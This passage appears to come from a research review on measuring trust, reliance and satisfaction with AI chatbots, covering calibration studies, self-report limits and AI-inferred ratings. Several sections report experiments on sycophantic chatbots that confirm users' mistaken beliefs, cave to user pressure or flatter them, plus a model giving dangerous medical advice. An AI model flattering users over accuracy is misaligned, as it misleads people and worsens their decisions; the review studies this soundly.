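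The paper also reports negative correlations within its three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), which are inconsistent with the pooled correlation of 0.425. The groups hardly differed in trust or in how often they used the verdicts, so pooling them could not turn three negative correlations into a positive one. The three average −0.29, the correlation the paper gives between trust and the use of *evidence*, so they may belong to that analysis. The positive figure fits the paper's other results better, but it needs to be confirmed from the data.

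The correlation may also understate the link between trust and reliance, because eight yes-or-no decisions are a rough measure of how much a person relies on an AI, and random error in either measure weakens a correlation. But the correlation could also be inflated, because people rated their trust after making the decisions, and someone who has just used most of the verdicts may conclude that they must trust the system.

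*PaperTrail* (2026) studied people who used a language model to answer questions about research papers, and measured reliance by how little they edited the model's text. Trust and reliance correlated at 0.57 with an ordinary interface, but not significantly with one that linked each claim to its evidence. People who can check a claim may decide by checking it, and so depend less on their general opinion of the model. A non-significant correlation in one study is weak evidence for this explanation, but it does suggest that no single correlation describes the relationship between trust and reliance.

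*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports the relationship between trust and reliance as error rates instead of a correlation. Among people using a language model assistant, those who rated their trust below 5 had an under-reliance rate of 65.1%, and those who rated it above 8 had an over-reliance rate of 56.4%. These ratings were good enough to be useful, since the two rates fell to 44.4% and 42.4% when the assistant responded to them, for example by giving distrustful users an argument for its answer.

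Jones and colleagues give no coefficient, but in their first experiment students rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and still sided with it 61% of the time. Without feedback, students' ratings reflected the assistants' accuracy better than their choices did. They judged that the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes than the other two but followed all three equally, so they seem to have noticed a difference without acting on it.

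### Whether behaviour measures trust

Researchers usually define trust as an attitude and reliance as one of its possible effects. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may have to rely on a system they distrust. A person may also trust a system but ignore it because they already know the answer. On this view, the share of advice that people accept does not measure trust, however carefully a researcher calculates it. The two are easy to confuse. Jones and colleagues carefully separate trust from reliance in their discussion, but their abstract describes people as trusting helpful models "67% vs 21% of the time", which are rates of following advice.

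Miller argues that trust means accepting that one could be harmed, and that filling in a questionnaire carries no such risk. He distinguishes perceived trust, which questionnaires measure, from demonstrated trust, which people show by relying on a system, and cites experiments in which the two did not correspond. He models his test on the trust fall, in which a person falls backwards and relies on others to catch them. Participants first get to know a system, then decide, without seeing the system's answer, whether to hand each problem over or solve it themselves.

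In the two-answer experiment, people see the advice and can judge whether it sounds right, so they may switch because the argument is good, without particularly trusting its source. In the trust fall, people hand over a problem without seeing the system's answer, so they can rely only on their opinion of the system. The trust fall is therefore a purer measure of trust in a system, while the two-answer experiment is closer to how people use a chatbot.

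Miller also requires that participants have something to lose and know it. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for right answers, so a student who took bad advice lost nothing. Their experiments, like much of the field's work, are good evidence about reliance, but neither camp would count them as a measure of trust. Economists' investment games use real money so that participants have something to lose, though they were designed to measure trust between people.

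Researchers disagree about how to measure trust partly because they define it differently. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, found that researchers seldom build a definition of trust into their experiments, which leads to exaggerated or incomparable findings. Their supplementary materials list definitions from only 24 of about 80 studies. Some describe an attitude, some a willingness to be vulnerable and some a willingness to act on recommendations, and each requires a different experiment. Miller himself does not want to abolish questionnaires, since a system that people use but dislike relying on also has a problem. Collecting both questionnaire and behavioural data is sensible, provided that researchers report a 61% rate of following advice as a rate of following advice and not as a level of trust.

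### Artificial tasks and open-ended conversations

Researchers can calculate both rates of appropriate reliance only when they know the right answer, which restricts experiments to quizzes, verdicts on claims and similar tasks. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven simulated the AI and 20 mostly used lay people or crowd workers, who have little reason to make an effort. Earlier work cited in the review suggests that people over-rely less when a mistake would have consequences for them, such as sending an unprofessional email to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. Laboratory experiments may therefore overestimate over-reliance in decisions that people care about. This is less reassuring when even a careful person cannot check the answer.

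The form of the advice also matters, and many older experiments used a bare prediction. Jones and colleagues had some people talk with an assistant and gave others a one-line message with its answer. On a question that people had answered correctly and very confidently, 42% switched to the wrong answer after a conversation and 17% after the message. Experiments with one-line predictions therefore probably understate how much people rely on a chatbot that can argue.

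In ordinary use there may be no single piece of advice to accept. Someone who asks a chatbot how to deal with a difficult colleague might get six suggestions, try one, soften another and forget the rest. Weight of advice and the two rates have no meaning here, because nobody knows which suggestions were right. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same point about personal and moral advice, and instead studies which of several AI advisors people choose.

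Other substitutes have their own problems. *PaperTrail* uses light editing of a chatbot's text as its measure, but light editing may indicate either over-reliance or a text that needed no changes. Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they show what users say next and reveal little about their beliefs or later decisions. For example, a user who replies "thanks, that helps" may not act on the answer.

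### What people say they would do

Because reliance is hard to observe, many researchers ask people about it. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, 2025) presents a trust questionnaire with two factors, one of them called "reliance on LLMs". The name is easy to misread, because the factor is based on respondents' answers, not on observations of them using a model.

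*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the uses and limits of self-reported trust. The study tested how warnings affect people's trust in language models for health information. It randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the usual one-line disclaimer or a set of cards explaining the risks of language models. All participants then clicked through five prepared conversations on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness, and answered questions. The trust scale included items on following advice, such as "I would confidently act on the advice I was given by them".

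The cards lowered average trust to 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for the disclaimer, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. They also lowered willingness to follow advice. People's confidence in deciding when to use a language model for health questions was 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be chance.

Nobody in the study had a health decision to make or any advice to act on, so the result does not show that warnings reduce reliance. The correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 between trust and reliance in other studies suggest that lower trust would go with somewhat less reliance on average. They do not show that a warning that lowers trust would also lower reliance, or that it would make people more selective about when they rely on advice.

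Zhou and colleagues did not score behaviour because most people who look up a symptom cannot verify the answer, and the decision that matters may be whether to take the question to a chatbot at all. Researchers could observe that decision directly. They could give people who have a real question a choice between a chatbot, a search engine and a call to a nurse, record which they use, and ask a week later what they did. A clinician would still have to judge, case by case, whether the chatbot was the right choice.

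## Whether users' ratings match their results

A person can enjoy using a chatbot, trust it and still come away with the wrong answer. To find out how often this happens, researchers need the same people to rate the chatbot and complete a test or task that someone else can mark. They can then check whether satisfied users did better than dissatisfied ones, or whether better-liked chatbots led to better results.

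### Feeling of learning and test scores

The best-known mismatch in education comes from a study that did not involve AI. In 2019 Louis Deslauriers and colleagues at Harvard compared two ways of teaching the same physics material: polished lectures and classes where students worked through problems. Students learned more by working through problems but felt they had learned more from the lectures. They seem to have taken the effort of solving problems as a sign of poor learning.

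Learners might prefer an AI tutor that explains to one that makes them work. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) tested both kinds on 400 American adults who could not yet write an equation for the length of a fence around a field. Everyone practised three such problems and got feedback after each attempt. One group saw only the correct equation, a second also saw a standard explanation, and a third saw that explanation plus a few sentences from a language model about their own mistake. The fourth group chatted with a language model that asked leading questions until they found the equation, and gave it to them if they hadn't after six replies. Everyone then rated the feedback and how well the instruction had prepared them, and took a five-question test.

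| Comparison (in standard deviations) | Helpfulness of feedback | How well prepared people felt | Test score on practised skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning tutor against written explanations | 0.34 higher | 0.52 higher | 0.24 higher |
| Written explanations against the correct equation alone | about 0.34 higher | about 0.16 higher | about 0.11 higher |

The second row is calculated from the published comparisons, and every figure has a margin of error of about 0.24. The tutor that made people work got better ratings and better results, the opposite of the pattern at Harvard. Its users practised for 13.3 minutes, against about seven for the readers of explanations, yet they found the session less frustrating. The tutor guided them to the right answer after 64% of their mistakes, which may be why they didn't resent the effort.

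Asher and colleagues conclude that explanations improved people's opinion of the feedback but did not reliably improve their scores. That is a fair conclusion about the helpfulness ratings, but when people judged how well prepared they were, their answers were much closer to the test results, and the remaining gap could easily be chance. Asking people whether an explanation was helpful therefore seems to produce more favourable ratings than asking whether they are ready for the test.

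Among learners with the questioning tutor, those who solved a problem at the first attempt did much better on the test (0.70 standard deviations for each problem) but felt only slightly better prepared by the instruction (0.14). They may have judged accurately, since someone who can already do the problems will score well and can truthfully report that the lesson added little. A weak correlation between felt learning and final scores is therefore poor evidence that learners misjudge themselves, and researchers should compare felt learning with the learning gain.

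Experience with a tool may also improve people's judgement of it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students predicted how much AI would raise their own test scores. Those without AI expected a gain of 25.5 percentage points, and those with it expected 3.0. The measured gain was 3.9 points. The students with AI estimated its effect fairly accurately even though both groups underestimated their scores, which they put at about 37% when the average was 51%.

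*Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (2025) reports a similar change after a lesson on using chatbots to learn. The correlation between students' confidence in this skill and their measured ability was −0.15 before the lesson and 0.54 afterwards. However, the published p-values imply that these figures are based on about 22 and 16 students respectively, too few to be sure that students became better at judging their own ability.

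### Chatbots that agree with their users

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them, even when criticism would be more useful. It is a likely cause of high ratings despite poor results, because people enjoy being told they are right even when they are wrong.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) built two chatbots to help students repair faulty machine learning programs. One confirmed students' mistaken theories about what was wrong, and the other corrected them. Each of 24 students repaired one program with each chatbot. With the corrective chatbot, they achieved on average 49.3% of the possible improvement in the program's accuracy. With the agreeable one, they achieved 4.8%, which was not distinguishable from no improvement.

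The students' ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly. With only 24 students, a modest difference in ratings could have gone undetected, although the difference in results was large enough to detect in the same group. The students did rate their own improvement and engagement higher with the corrective chatbot, but several attributed this to how they had phrased their questions. Only seven described a difference related to agreeableness, and half noticed no difference.

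One student insisted that a program was not overfitting (fitting its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones). The corrective chatbot rightly disagreed, but the student ignored its advice and later gave it a low rating for reliability because they still thought it was wrong. Users who hold a misconception can therefore give a chatbot a lower rating for being accurate.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied advice on quarrels in two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In the first, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an AI reply that either supported them or didn't. In the second, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of conversation.

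| Effect of the agreeable AI on average ratings | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the AI's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the agreeable AI more and were more willing to use it again. The imagined disputes provide better evidence that it worsened people's judgement, because that judgement could be compared with the verdict of outsiders. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, and some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. Both experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they reconciled.

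In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran one language model under four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy before agreement, two told it to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and the fourth left it at its default. They first tested each version on factual questions while a scripted user kept insisting on a different answer. Then 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the versions.

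| Version | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| Default | 59.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% |

People gave the accurate version an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable version. The accurate version also scored lower than the default for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). A developer who relied on these ratings would have dropped the most accurate version. The ratings also did not distinguish the default from the strongly agreeable version, although one was right seven times as often as the other under pressure.

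This does not show that people prefer false answers, because the policy discussions had no right answers and the accuracy figures came from a separate test. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so people may have disliked the tone rather than the disagreement. In a second experiment, 198 other people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written. Another language model gave the finished emails similar marks whichever version people had used. Choosing a chatbot by its ratings may therefore do little harm when the task is easy and the user can do it alone.

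### Satisfaction and completed tasks

*GAUGE* (2026) compares ratings of agents with their success at carrying out tasks for simulated users. A panel of people read 150 transcripts without knowing whether the agent had succeeded, and rated each for satisfaction, respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether the user would return. The correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.147. With 150 transcripts, the true correlation probably lies between about −0.30 and 0.01, so satisfaction was practically useless for identifying successful conversations.

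The other four ratings did no better. They correlated with one another and with satisfaction at between 0.61 and 0.97, so all five questions effectively measured whether the conversation felt good. However, the panel members were onlookers, and a real customer who never received the promised refund would eventually find out and might rate the conversation differently.

People who use a model themselves may not do much better. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used two questionnaires, one about accepting new technology and one about impressions of machines, to measure how people's opinions of language models changed with use. How well the person and the model had performed did not predict the change on either questionnaire (standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11, both compatible with zero). The change was larger for people whose expectations the model had met (0.47 and 0.50)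 and for people who had become more confident in their own abilities (0.47 and 0.36).

These last figures probably overstate the influence of expectations, because the same people supplied both numbers. Suppose 30% of the variance in every rating comes from the respondent's mood that day. Mood alone will then make two ratings of unrelated qualities correlate at 0.3. A score marked by someone else doesn't share this source of variance, which puts it at a disadvantage in predicting ratings.

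### Errors that users do not see

Users' ratings can't reflect mistakes that the users miss. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios. They asked participants what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one language model from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used their usual sources, mostly a search engine or a health website.

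The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the control group, and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. Many users did not pick up correct suggestions, and many left out symptoms, which can still happen with newer models that know more medicine.

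The transcripts show that users could tell little about the quality of the advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users gave in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could see the other's conversation, so the user who received the dangerous advice had no reason to rate it lower.

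Fluent conversation can also make a system seem competent. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of research on robots that run on language models, reports that people consistently rate robots as more intelligent when their dialogue improves. Better dialogue is a real improvement, and it may be the most important one for a companion robot, but it is weak evidence that what a system says is true. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study explained a medical decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In earlier experiments, confident wording raised the ratings of both right and wrong answers.

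Ease can mislead people in the same way. The Turkish students with ordinary GPT-4 saw their practice grades improve but couldn't see that their exam grades would be lower. However, Asher and colleagues' participants liked the tutor that took them twice as long, so people don't always prefer the easy option. They may be judging by whether they seem to be succeeding, and a chatbot can create that impression either by teaching them or by doing the work for them.

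### Where ratings and results agree

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that more flattery did not always raise chatbots' ratings, which suggests that people don't judge chatbots mainly by how pleasant they are. Their experiment covered 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Each person faced ten of the decisions. They first reported which way they were leaning, and then the software randomly gave them no chatbot, an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

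Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet on the tasks with right answers, it improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations and made them more confident in their decisions. It also brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to drive them apart.

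The more sycophantic chatbot, which gave more slanted advice, brought people together less. People also rated it as less useful and less enjoyable. They were slightly less willing to use it for a later decision, in a question designed so that their answer had consequences, though this result is weak (p < 0.10).

This can be reconciled with the other experiments because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable AI with one that took the other side, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already agreeable AI with one that overdid it. Naveed and Fain likewise found that extra agreeableness did not raise ratings above those of the default model. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), trust and perceived competence rose as replies went from critical to neutral or supportive, then fell when replies became flattering. Developers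 may therefore be able to tell from ratings that a chatbot has begun to flatter users, but they are less likely to learn that its ordinary level of agreement is already too high.

There is less evidence that ratings predict continued use. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return, and Conlon and Schwardmann asked about a later decision in the same experiment. Neither team recorded which chatbot people chose the following week. In the 30-day mindfulness trial, people used the tool with the highest usability score least regularly, though this may have been chance.

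### Five experts and a process-modelling assistant

Most evaluations of new chatbots are much smaller than these experiments, and many collect only ratings. *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev, 2026) evaluates KICoPro, a chatbot that turns a written description of a business process into a flow chart in a standard notation. Five experts from one organisation used it for two weeks, discussed it together for three and a half hours and then filled in three questionnaires: the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire, an adapted version of the Trust Scale for the AI Context, and eight new questions about the quality of the flow charts.

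| Questionnaire | Average (of 100) | Standard deviation | Approximate 95% interval | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 67.2 | 7.1 | 58 to 76 | 68 |
| Trust | 48.8 | 10.5 | 36 to 62 | 60 |
| Quality of the flow charts | 54.4 | 17.8 | 32 to 76 | none |

The intervals are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. They include both reference values, so the study cannot show whether KICoPro scores above or below either one. The usability score is calculated correctly. The formula that Holmes and colleagues printed for the questionnaire has the wrong constants and would have given 48.4.

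Lauer and colleagues' main finding is a "usability trust gap" between the chatbot KICoPro's scores of 67.2 for usability and 48.8 for trust. But the same score can mean different things on two different questionnaires, and some of the usability points are easy to earn. The experts found KICoPro welcoming and not unfriendly, so it scored 7.2 of the 8 points available for those two statements. None of the trust statements is as easy for a polite chatbot to satisfy.

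The answers to one trust statement are better evidence, because they show a problem without any comparison between questionnaires. The five experts gave an average of 1.8 out of 5 for whether they could rely on the tool to be correct, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Four must have answered 2 and one answered 1, so all five disagreed with the statement.

Lauer and colleagues report 54.4 for the eight questions on quality, but the averages work out at 56.9, and they don't explain the difference. They also wrongly mark the statement that the chatbot could not handle errors as a critical weakness, although the experts disagreed with it, giving it an average of 1.8.

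One expert gave the lowest total on all three questionnaires. Without that expert's scores, the average quality score would rise from 54.4 to about 62. The low scores could reflect a bad mood, but they could also reflect bad experiences with the tool, since this expert had struggled to get it to reconstruct processes from memory. All five experts filled in the forms after hours of hearing one another's complaints, so their answers are not independent.

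The discussion was more informative than the scores because it identified problems a developer can fix, which a trust score of 48.8 hardly does. Long descriptions produced flow charts with missing steps, and requests for a change sometimes altered parts that nobody had asked to change. The tool never produced a clarifying question when a description was ambiguous. The experts got better results by entering a description in pieces, but then had to keep track of how the pieces fitted together.

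These experts could see the mistakes, so their low trust may well have matched the tool's quality. The study cannot confirm this because its only numerical data are ratings. All five experts received the same two process descriptions, so the researchers could have drawn a reference chart for each, counted the missing and wrong steps, and compared the time taken with drawing by hand. One expert thought the tool slowed them down on complex processes.

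An objective count would matter even more for the tool's intended users, who have never drawn such a chart. The experts warned that beginners need better output than experts do, because beginners can't spot the errors. Beginners might well give the same flawed charts higher trust scores.

### Scores that language models infer from conversations

Asking people for ratings takes their time, so some researchers have a language model estimate users' satisfaction from the conversation. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a model scored users' satisfaction with coding help from one to five. Human reviewers checked the scores, treating words such as "no" as signs of dissatisfaction and thanks as a sign of satisfaction, and agreed with the model in over 87% of cases. However, the reviewers and the model read the same text, and nobody asked the programmers. Like a questionnaire,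 this method can miss faulty results, because a user who thanks the chatbot for code with a hidden bug will count as satisfied.

Human readers are not a firm standard either. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people each read 175 pairs of conversations and judged which system the user would have found more satisfying. They agreed with each other 47.4% of the time, while two AI judges agreed with them 59.0% of the time on average. This can happen if the AI's judgements contain less random error than the people's. Such an AI is a good substitute for a human reader, but the agreement does not show that either judges correctly how the user felt.

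An AI can also score the same conversation differently on a second run. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, divided 15 Polish call-centre conversations into 552 segments and had three models score each segment four times on a large set of measures, such as the caller's emotions and engagement. They calculated the intraclass correlation, here the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between segments rather than between runs. Of 213 measures, only 31 reached the "excellent" level of 0.90 in all three models. Counts and lengths tended to be more stable than measures that required interpretation.

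Averaging several runs improves the figure. If one run has a reliability of $r$, the average of $k$ runs has

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

so a measure with a reliability of 0.5 reaches 0.8 after four runs. With averaging, 89 measures were excellent in all three models. A call centre could therefore use many of these scores to study patterns across a large number of calls, but a chatbot that changes its tone because of one reading of one caller would often be responding to noise. Changing the model matters as well. The measures of personalisation had an average single-run reliability of 0.98 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.85 with its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

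Averaging the four runs removes only the variation between them. If a model always labels politeness as contentment, the error will appear in every run. Krzemińska and colleagues did not ask the callers how they felt, so even the 31 stable measures may be consistently wrong.

In *ConvScale* (Qin, Meng and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewed 18 people on the ten statements of a questionnaire about self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to cope with difficulties, and then estimated how each person would have rated every statement. The same people also filled in the questionnaire themselves. The averages did not differ significantly, and the two sets of totals correlated at 0.58. However, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.85 for people's own answers and only 0.60 for the AI's estimates, which is too low even for comparing groups by the usual standard.

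With 18 people, the true correlation could be from about 0.16 to 0.82, so the estimates might be nearly useless for individuals or quite good. When participants reviewed the 72 ratings on which the two methods had differed, they preferred the AI's in 38 cases and their own in 31. Some thought the interview had reminded them of abilities they had underrated, while others objected that the AI had generalised from one example. Qin and colleagues did not test interviews about a chatbot, which might go differently from interviews about oneself.

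Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people had. They were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. The scenarios in which they did well at naming conditions were not the ones in which people did well. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients would have overestimated how well people do with it and looked for problems in the wrong scenarios.
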